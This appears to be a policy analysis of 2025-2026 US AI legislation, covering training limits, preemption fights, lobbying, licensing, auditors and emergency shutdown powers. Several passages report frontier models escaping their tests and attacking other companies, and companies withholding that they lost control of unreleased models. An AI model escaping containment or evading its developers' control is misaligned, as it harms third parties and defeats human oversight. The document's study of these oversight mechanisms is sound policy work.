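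A limit on training looks easier to defend than either side's argument about output might suggest. A cap on operations applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on computer code, and courts are usually more lenient towards laws that regulate conduct for reasons unrelated to anyone's message. A rule ordering developers to remove certain opinions from their training data would be much harder to defend.

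Disclosure laws carry constitutional risk because they compel companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 requires AI companies to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, which is at least a little similar. Legislators whose main worry was the First Amendment would be unlikely to have chosen disclosure as the safe option, so free speech concerns probably explain very little of why most proposals leave training alone.

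Open weights caused more trouble in practice. SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company could still publish weights it could never recall. But the company also had to take reasonable care that modified versions did not pose an unreasonable risk. If someone else fine-tuned the published model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, that person became the responsible developer. Otherwise, the original company could be held responsible for changes it had not made and could not prevent. Opponents said this would discourage companies from publishing weights at all.

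This objection also has a constitutional version. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that an encryption program's source code was speech, and that the government could not require its author to get a licence before publishing it. The court later withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but never reheard it. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general right to distribute weights, because people run them on computers and do not read them.

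These are objections to controlling publication. A duty to report a planned run, or to secure a model while it trains, would not stop anyone from publishing the weights afterwards. The open-weight objection helps explain why SB 1047 had so many opponents, but not why its successors left out the duties unrelated to release.

### Too little evidence, and too few people to judge it

Before a training run, a developer can only guess which new abilities the model will gain. In 2024 there were also few public examples of a model doing serious harm on its own. Newsom's demand for empirical evidence was therefore reasonable for deciding which runs to forbid.

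Officials were poorly equipped to answer such a question anyway. CAISI, the federal tester, is small, and the draft Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for it, ten times its ceiling in the January 2026 spending package. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, argues that Congress should start building federal capacity now because the government cannot hire and train the necessary experts in a few months. He says AI may raise extremely serious security problems within ten years, possibly within two, and that only the federal government has the resources to deal with them. Even at its best, he says, the Illinois government has a small fraction of the federal government's ability to run a complicated auditing program for companies in other states.

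The government's weakness showed in June 2026, when officials used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Bullock says the officials were apparently caught by surprise and used legal powers that Congress never designed for AI.

Waiting for evidence is a problem because companies hold most of it. Officials cannot learn what half-trained models do unless a law or a voluntary agreement gives them access. Several of SB 1047's duties also did not depend on predicting what a model could do. Guarding the weights, being able to stop the run and writing down a test plan are sensible precautions whether or not the model is dangerous. The lack of evidence is a good explanation for why no state tried to cap training in 2024 or 2025, but a much weaker one for why the states dropped these precautions.

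### China and the fear of slowing down

Opponents of limits on AI development often argue that American limits would let China overtake the United States. They say that powerful AI gives a country military and economic advantages, and that China's government would not copy an American limit, so the world would be no safer. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes President Trump as fully committed to faster development because of Chinese competition, and reports that he called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

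The argument is strongest against a long halt by the United States alone. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are months behind the best closed ones, so a year's pause that no other country joined could well erase the American lead. A pause that China also observed would not have the same effect, but there is no sign of one. Justin Curl, a researcher at Anthropic, suggested in October that China's leaders worry less about AI safety because they have stronger means of control at home.

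Many rules on training would cause little or no delay, though, so the China argument hardly applies to them. Some would help against China. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect a model against sophisticated attackers before training it, and the bill was meant to cover attackers like Chinese intelligence services.

Rivalry with China explains a good deal about the White House's position, but less about California's. Newsom did not mention China in his veto message. He opened by saying that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and later warned against curtailing the innovation that serves the public. A governor with that many AI companies in his state has an obvious reason to listen when they say a bill will hurt them.

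### Lobbying and campaign money

SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all lost provisions before reaching their final texts, and the changes were consistently ones AI companies wanted. This does not prove that lobbying caused each change, since some legislators surely agreed with the companies, but it is hard to believe that lobbying made no difference.

Campaign money came later and on a larger scale. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, gets much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. Stan (2026) says in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, supports safety rules and has received $20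 million from Anthropic.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of campaign finance records for The Intercept, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. They spent $21.3 million of that (42 percent) supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Bores lost in June. He told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

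By 26 October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. The network had also moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog says these transfers broke the disclosure rules.

This money cannot explain the SB 1047 veto, because Leading the Future did not exist in 2024. It more likely deterred legislators who were considering strict bills in 2026. There is no way to know how many, because legislators don't usually announce bills they decide not to write. But the strictest proposals so far, including SB 27 and the SAFE AI Act, came out after Bores's defeat, so many sponsors were not deterred.

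### The fight over preemption

Members of Congress have often argued more about which state laws to preempt than about what a federal law should require. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws, with almost nothing to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Representative Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that included preemption, and found Representative Trahan. Bullock says Trahan agreed because of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks.

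For three years, their draft, the Great American AI Act, would displace any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing the training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens after deployment and enforce general laws, such as those on fraud.

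A question-and-answer document from Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The document also listed AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Bullock thinks courts would apply the preemption more broadly. In earlier cases, judges considered a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, and federal law barred states from giving such orders. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state rule on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

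Bullock worries most about the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, such as SB 27 and AB 1. A limit on the computing power used to develop stronger AI is plainly a regulation of development, and the draft contained no federal limit to replace it. For three years, neither states nor federal officials would have had the power to restrict training.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called its preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework so far, but concluded that it would do more harm than good unless its preemption was narrowed.

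The July version of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption of state law. It would stop states from adding duties on the subjects the Act itself covers, such as safety frameworks, release reports and incidents. A state limit on training is a different subject and would have a better chance of surviving, although companies would argue the opposite in court. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that many Democrats still considered the bill a nonstarter because of its preemption, and that party leaders also resented Trahan for bypassing them.

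By then preemption was disappearing from new proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, published a framework that called for constant oversight of frontier models and did not discuss preemption. The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

Preemption accounts for much of the federal deadlock. Many Republicans wanted it in exchange for any safety rule, many Democrats refused, and for more than a year the two sides hardly discussed whether a federal law should cover training. Preemption had less influence on the three state laws, which their legislatures passed anyway.

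### What changed in 2026

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with far stronger cyber capabilities than earlier ones. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed security worries about AI and focused on blocking state laws. Within weeks, Bullock writes, senior officials were talking about balancing innovation with safety, and even considering requiring companies to get approval before releasing models, as drugmakers must for drugs. The executive order on voluntary testing followed in June.

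Over the summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their tests and attacked other companies. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed, according to Kuang. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and several other industry leaders endorsed the call. Industry leaders were now asking for rules on development, which legislators had been told for two years would ruin the industry.

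On 16 September twenty organisations and five individuals, including Bores, wrote to Senate leaders. The organisations ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. In the letter, which ARI published, they asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models and of AI development, and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. They wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Their requests are moderate for people who believe that, since they did not ask for a cap on training, a pause or a ban on superintelligence, though they described their list as a minimum.

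Two days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including independent verification and a way to shut down dangerous models. The order did not itself require a shutoff, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) pointed out. But he was asking for a version of something he had vetoed two years earlier. In November, his administration recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, according to the governor's office.

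This reversal is consistent with what he wrote in 2024. He had asked for evidence, and the incidents provided some. A simpler explanation is that he was a likely presidential candidate and noticed that the public was alarmed. His behaviour would be the same under either explanation, and both are probably true.

The next governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January and has called the recommendations a starting point. He promises to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). He wants robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026). That list doesn't include a cap on self-improvement, so his support for SB 27's central idea is less certain than his support for stronger rules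 in general. Becerra could call a special session, in which new laws could take effect at once. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for the laws before they pass.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign, though technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed lost. Many Republicans lost that week, with and without help from AI companies, so Public First overstated the result when it called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

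Even after the election, Democrats will need Republican support to pass federal AI laws, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto whatever passes. Some Republicans have become more open to regulating AI. Representative Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". That is still a more modest measure than a limit on how large a model a company may train.

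### The case against rules on development today

Those who still oppose such rules have had to adjust their arguments. Adam Thierer, a longtime critic of AI regulation, says there will be no compromise on a national framework unless Cantwell gets serious about preempting state regulation of frontier models. He has a point that a framework without preemption would struggle to get the votes. A company that faced different waiting periods in California and New York would also have a fair complaint, but the three existing state laws are so alike that conflicting rules are mostly a concern for the future.

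Other objections concern who would be in charge. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind says that too much of the AI safety community reads the same things and has the same friends, and so makes the same errors. If he is right, a small state office staffed from that community and able to limit development could be confidently wrong, with nobody nearby to correct it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that the world should accept some bad things happening in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to decide how to use it. This principle works well enough for ordinary products, whose harms are limited and fall mostly on people who chose to use them, but it is much harder to apply to a catastrophe that would also hit everyone else.

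The summer's incidents are weaker evidence for limiting training than supporters of limits tend to assume. A rule on how companies isolate their tests would directly address failures like the one in July without restricting the size of training runs. An opponent of compute caps can accept everything that happened in 2026 and still argue that it calls for better containment. To answer that argument, supporters of limits have to point to recursive self-improvement. If each model helps to build a stronger one, containment that works for one model may fail for a model two generations later, and the company may not have had time to find out. Whether that risk justifies limiting development depends on how fast this process would run, which nobody has yet been able to show.

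## Who can test, license or stop a model

No American law specifically empowers officials to stop a dangerous AI model, either during training or at release. But in 2026 officials used persuasion and export law to delay one release and restrict two other models. Several bills before Congress and the California legislature would create formal powers, a few of which would cover models still in training.

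The table lists the main powers from weakest to strongest.

| Power | Who acts | Evidence | Stage | Legal standard | Can it halt training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | CAISI, if the company agrees | Tests on models the company shares | Usually just before release | None | No |
| Private audit | An auditor the company hires | Company records, staff and systems | Any time after the audits begin | Under the July FRONTIER Act, benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | No, but the auditor can alert officials |
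| Mandatory government testing | Federal evaluators | Their own tests | Before internal use or release | Safety standards set by the government | Not by itself |
| Approval before release | A federal regulator | Auditors' findings | Before release | The regulator must approve the model | No |
| Emergency stop | A cabinet secretary or a state office | Whatever is available at the time | Any stage the law names | Usually a serious and immediate danger | Yes, if the law covers development |

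One bill can contain several of these powers. The FRONTIER Act, for example, combines private audits with emergency stops.

### Voluntary testing and White House pressure

Most of the federal government's current arrangements come from the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to Roll Call (2026), the order set up voluntary reviews by federal agencies of new frontier models. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates the order to the day before OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law, on 2 June.

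In a voluntary review, the company decides which model to hand over and when. No law sets a passing score, so a company could legally release or keep training a model that did badly.

Refusing a government request is harder in practice. OpenAI held back the full release of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks at the administration's request. A company that refused would have to consider what else the government could do to it, such as imposing export controls like those on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June.

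Export controls could also disrupt a training run. American export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. If officials applied those rules to the weights of an unfinished model, many of the company's engineers might have to stop working on it. The remaining staff could continue, so this would be a clumsy way to slow a run and would not stop it.

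The White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) has set a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. No federal statute requires them to do so, so the government would need other leverage to enforce the deadline. Hiring an auditor does not by itself give the auditor any power over a model.

Hashim and colleagues say a licensing law would formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, releasing a model already depends to a large extent on federal approval. This approval has no statutory criteria, no deadline for a decision and no appeal, so officials can respond quickly to a new danger but can also favour one company over another. The next president could drop the arrangement. It also does little to control training, because officials mostly see the models that companies choose to show them.

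The organisations that wrote to Senate leaders in September accepted that the voluntary agreements had given the government a better view of frontier development. In their letter, which ARI published, they still called for mandatory audits because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They also complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, which a company can leave out of a voluntary review.

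### Private auditors with a government licence

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to hire an IVO. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The bill text on Rep. Trahan's website would entitle the IVO to see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. The IVO's work would cover models the developer uses internally as well as those it sells.

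An ordinary assessment would go as follows:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its own account, including the IVO's opinion.

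If a model gains a new ability that makes an earlier finding wrong, the IVO has seven days to send a supplementary report. If the IVO decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The IVO cannot order the developer to do anything. The Act would set fines for refusing access or missing a deadline, but not for rejecting the IVO's advice. A developer could apparently answer every recommendation with a refusal and still comply. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and those rules could close this gap.

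The IVO would judge whether the developer keeps catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, which the Act defines as a level that the model's expected benefits outweigh. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion of benefits and carries a 10 percent chance of an accident causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. Most people would probably object to a company taking that chance with other people's property, and even more so with their lives.

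ARI objects that the July version lets developers make this calculation themselves when they decide whether to release a risky model. IVOs would check the developer's methods, but the developer would not need anyone's permission to release the model. ARI credits the bill with letting the government halt a deployment afterwards. Its objection is still strong, because the company receives much of the benefit from a release while the public bears much of the risk.

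Supporters think IVOs can keep up with the technology better than a statute can. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal to date because it doesn't fix detailed technical standards in law. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, supports having several verifiers compete to improve their methods and letting the government revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails.

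Verifiers could also compete by being easy to please, since the developer chooses which one to hire. The main protection against this is that an IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Lawsuits would add very little pressure, because an IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

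Trahan announced an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November (Targeted News Service), the same day the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline. The revision still relies on IVOs and lets the government block dangerous models, but it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three December proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

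### Government evaluators and binding standards

Under the SAFE AI Act, federal evaluators working inside the companies would test a model before the company deployed it internally or externally. The model would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Testing before internal use would close much of the internal-deployment gap. In the earlier example, the company could not use model B for its own research in May until the evaluators had tested it. The company could still train B in the meantime, but on-site evaluators would have a good chance of hearing about a worrying result in April, whereas an outside auditor might not learn of it until the next assessment. The draft would separately let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow.

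The bill's sponsors describe it differently. In the announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says companies should show they have done their homework before their systems "go into wide use", which sounds like a rule about release. Jacobs emphasises models that break out of tests, which can happen long before release. The draft's tests before internal use are closer to her concern.

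Most of the Act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, the evaluators would start work in January 2029. If the largest training run kept growing about fivefold a year, as it has recently, it would be roughly eleven times bigger by then. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem, which seems right if recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027.

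Some delay is unavoidable because CAISI would have to hire evaluators and write standards that can withstand a lawsuit. But some duties could take effect before the full 18 months are up. A company could hand over its existing test results within weeks of the law's passage, before CAISI had any standard to judge them by.

The July FRONTIER Act has nearly the same problem, though critics have paid it less attention. Officials would have 180 days to write rules for IVOs, and developers would have at least a year after the first IVO was licensed to hire one. If officials took the full 180 days and licensed an IVO the day they finished the rules, the audits would also begin about 18 months after enactment.

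The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim usually has to prove that the developer was careless, which can be very difficult when the developer holds all the records of the test that went wrong. After an incident like the one in July, a company in Hugging Face's position could have a much simpler claim for its losses, depending on how the final text treats a developer that took reasonable care.

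A company that expects to pay for accidents may pause a training run, but liability would not give anyone else the power to halt it. This incentive works well for accidents the company can afford. A company worth $100 billion has little financial reason to distinguish between a $200 billion disaster and a $2 trillion one, because either would bankrupt it.

PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California lawmakers want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models. The bill is probably AB 1. If so, the state would rely on independent auditors rather than its own staff to do the checking.

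The July FRONTIER Act would preempt new state duties on third-party auditing, including any requirement that developers get certification or approval before developing or training a model. That provision would very likely make the auditors inside California companies unlawful. The revised version would not affect them.

### Approval before release

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on IVOs to examine the models. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had already called for a law requiring truly independent monitors inside every AI company.

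A licence and an emergency stop differ mainly in what happens if officials do nothing. A model that needs a licence stays off the market until officials approve it, whereas one subject only to an emergency stop goes on sale unless they gather the evidence and issue an order in time. Licensing therefore makes more sense when a release is dangerous and irreversible, as it may be when a company publishes a model's weights.

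Some companies have supported licensing. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly argued in 2023 for licensing powerful frontier models, before the politics turned against regulation.

One good argument against licensing is that large companies can afford to wait for approval and to employ people who know how to get it, so a licence may protect them from smaller rivals. Another is that an administration can delay the application of a company it dislikes. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 suggests that this second risk is more than hypothetical. A licensing statute could address much of it with a deadline for each decision, published criteria and a right to appeal, none of which the present informal system has.

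The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, requires approval to release a model. A requirement of this kind does not control training. A company could train one model, find it too dangerous to sell, and use it for research on the next without ever applying for approval. A law could instead require a licence before a training run begins, as nuclear law does before a company builds a reactor.

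### Emergency stops

The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency power of any of these texts. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Because this power covers development, the bill is one of the few federal proposals that could halt a training run.

The procedure has several steps.

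**Notice.** The Secretary normally warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem. If the danger is too immediate for that, the Secretary can skip this step and explain why in writing.

The provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. At this stage, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists.

The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.

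A provisional order lapses within 45 days unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order. To do so, the Secretary must make a written finding that includes the facts and reasons behind it. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding for each renewal.

A company could therefore have to stop for up to 135 days before the first renewal. During the provisional period, it could sue only on constitutional grounds. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The judge would review whether the Secretary had acted unreasonably or unlawfully, without deciding afresh whether the model was dangerous. The order would normally stay in force during the case.

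Stopping a training run by mistake would be expensive but not ruinous. If a run uses 100,000 chips that each rent for $2 an hour, leaving them idle would cost $4.8 million a day, or $216 million over 45 days. The loss would often be smaller, because the order would apply to one model and the company could use the chips for something else. Engineers could also resume training from the last saved copy once the order ended.

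The fine for disobeying would be up to $10 million a day. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than two hours, so the fine alone might not deter it from finishing a model it thought would win the market. The criminal penalty is a stronger deterrent, because anyone who wilfully broke an order, or told others to, could go to prison for up to ten years.

An order would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs or weights. If the Secretary stopped B, the company could not distil B into a smaller model and use that instead. It might be able to train a new model from scratch using what it had learned about how to build B, but the Secretary could then add that model to the order.

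Another provision would limit the government's power by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over an action that bypassed Section 8. The provision might prevent a repeat of the export controls in June, or an informal demand to delay a release, if officials gave catastrophic risk as their reason. Officials who gave a different national security reason would have a better chance in court, so the provision might mainly change the reasons they give.

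The AI Kill Switch Act, from Lieu and Moran, would give a similar power to the Homeland Security Secretary. The Secretary could order a company to slow or shut down an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's office. The office's description includes no requirement that the harm be imminent. If the bill's text doesn't either, this power would be considerably broader than the one in the July FRONTIER Act.

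The kill-switch bill would also require developers to keep the technical ability to carry out a shutdown order. This is sensible, because an order would not stop copies of a model running where the developer cannot reach them.

The two bills, both introduced in the House on 23 July, do not fit together well. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises this kind of emergency action unless it expressly refers to section 8. If Congress passed both bills without fixing this, a developer could argue that Homeland Security had no power to stop a model over an imminent catastrophe, which is what a kill switch is for.

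Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, without the 18-month wait. Jacobs says these powers would apply to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". AB 1 would let a California office order a company to suspend a model's training. A state order would work even if the federal government did not act, and most leading developers have their headquarters in California.

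Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has also proposed a Secure AI Development Act. Hashim and colleagues do not include it among the three serious frontier bills in Congress. The bill's title is not evidence that it would let officials halt training, because "secure development" could mean anything from protecting model weights against theft to stopping a training run.

### Anthropic's draft and the role of the courts

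The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would require the government to go to court before blocking a model. The Commerce Department would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

The July FRONTIER Act uses the same figures in its definition of catastrophic risk, so an incident like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall short under both it and Anthropic's draft. Anthropic's draft is weaker because of who decides whether to stop a model, and when. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary stop a model immediately and defend the decision later, while under Anthropic's draft the model would keep running until a judge ruled against the company.

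Hashim reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. A judge with no technical training would have to weigh the company's experts against the government's. The judge would also have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, points out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

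Critics also dislike that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, with no licence and no federal standards to meet. Bullock predicts they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

The draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which would clearly rule out AB 1's power to suspend training. Calvin thinks court orders restricting frontier development would probably be harder to get than under existing law. The government might therefore have fewer ways to block dangerous models than it has now, even though the bill is presented as giving it a way to do so.

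Hashim credits the draft with some improvements over the July FRONTIER Act. The draft has good rules on company security and deals with containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. He thinks these improvements are much less important than the weak auditing and the difficulty of blocking a model.

After the leak, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. In these remarks he partly conceded the complaint about preemption, but he did not defend making the government go to court first.

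After the export controls in June, Anthropic has good reason to want a judge to check a cabinet secretary's power over it, and its competitors would want the same under a president who disliked them. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic seems more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it will be unable to enforce them against everyone.

The critics have the stronger argument because a delayed order can do far more harm than a mistaken one. A company loses money and time if a secretary wrongly stops its model for a few weeks, but if a judge takes that long to stop a model that can help someone cause a pandemic, the order may come too late. Still, the FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary court review is a long time to leave a company without protection from a hostile official. Congress could let an order take effect at once and have a judge review the evidence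 within ten days or so, which would protect companies from abuse without leaving a dangerous model running.

### A dangerous ability halfway through training

Suppose that in April the company is halfway through training B, having used 6 × 10^25 of the 1.2 × 10^26 operations the run will take. Staff test a saved copy and find that it can help a novice make a biological weapon in ways that no public source can. Nobody has used B except to test it. The company wants to finish the run and add safeguards afterwards.

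| Text | Who could order a stop | What would justify it | Could it halt the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current federal practice | Nobody under a law written for this | Officials' own judgement | Only if the company agrees |
| State laws in force | Nobody directly | A broken promise in the company's framework could lead to a fine | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if unfinished B counts as a frontier model |
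| FRONTIER Act, revised | The federal government | A dangerous model | Probably, if it keeps the July wording on development |
| MONITOR Act | The federal government | A dangerous model | Not by refusing a licence; perhaps through its separate power to block models |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Serious and immediate danger | Probably, if the emergency power covers development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | The system can cause catastrophic harm | Probably, if unfinished B counts as a system |
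| California AB 1 | A state office | A severe threat | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Perhaps, but only after a court case |

AB 1 is clearest, because it expressly covers training and its lower threshold of 10^25 operations would already include B. The July FRONTIER Act is less clear, and the company's lawyers would have at least three arguments.

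They would first say that B, at 6 × 10^25 operations, is not yet a frontier model, since the Act's definitions leave the same gap as SB 53's. The government could reply that a developer can "initiate" the training of a frontier model only if a model can count as one before its training is finished. The government's reading is better, though a judge could accept either. Arguing that a model is not yet a frontier model would not help the companies with the largest runs, because a run of 5 × 10^27 operations passes the threshold when it is 2 percent complete.

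The lawyers might also argue that B is not in commerce. The Act covers models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and so far only the company's testers have had access to B. This argument is probably weaker, because courts read phrases about commerce broadly and the company is building B to sell it. It would be weaker still from May, when B started doing research for the company.

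The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. On that wording, the risk must be present or impending, but the deaths can be some way off. This weakens what may be the company's best argument, that no catastrophe is imminent while B sits on a secure server. The definition also covers risks from storing a model, so if B's weights are poorly protected, the Secretary could argue that thieves might take them tomorrow. The company has a good case for finishing the run under supervision if the weights are very well protected.

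The Secretary could stop all of a model's development, stop only part of it, or let it continue subject to specified safeguards. For example, an order might allow the company to keep testing B but forbid further training, or let the run continue only after the company had moved the weights to a more secure system.

Someone would still have to tell the Secretary about B. A dangerous ability is not by itself a critical safety incident under the July FRONTIER Act, so the company would not have to report it within 72 hours. If the company is a very large developer, its IVO might find the test result in the company's records. If the IVO learned of the result on 10 April and judged the risk imminent the same day, the Secretary would have to be told by 13 April and could issue an order that day. Without an IVO, the Secretary might first learn of the result from a quarterly summary, and the company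 could have finished training B by then.

For about the first 18 months under either the July FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary would have an emergency power but no licensed auditors or resident evaluators to advise on when to use it. The Secretary would have to rely on whistleblowers and voluntary testing. Congress could reduce that reliance by requiring companies to report dangerous test results, including those from models still in training, from the day the law takes effect. The same amendment could define a frontier model to include any model that its developer *intends* to train past the threshold, so the company could no longer use its first argument about B.

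## How bills define superintelligence, and proposals to ban it

Most frontier laws and bills cover the largest models without mentioning superintelligence. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, defines 22 terms but not superintelligence. The Act covers models based on the amount of computation used to train them, so it would cover a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but not a superintelligent one trained with 9 × 10^25. Two federal bills do define superintelligence. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal want the government to study it, and Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, want to ban it.

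### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

A law that never mentions superintelligence can still address it through the harm it aims to prevent. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of the following:

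- gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have nearly the same definition. The draft Great American AI Act left out the single-incident condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

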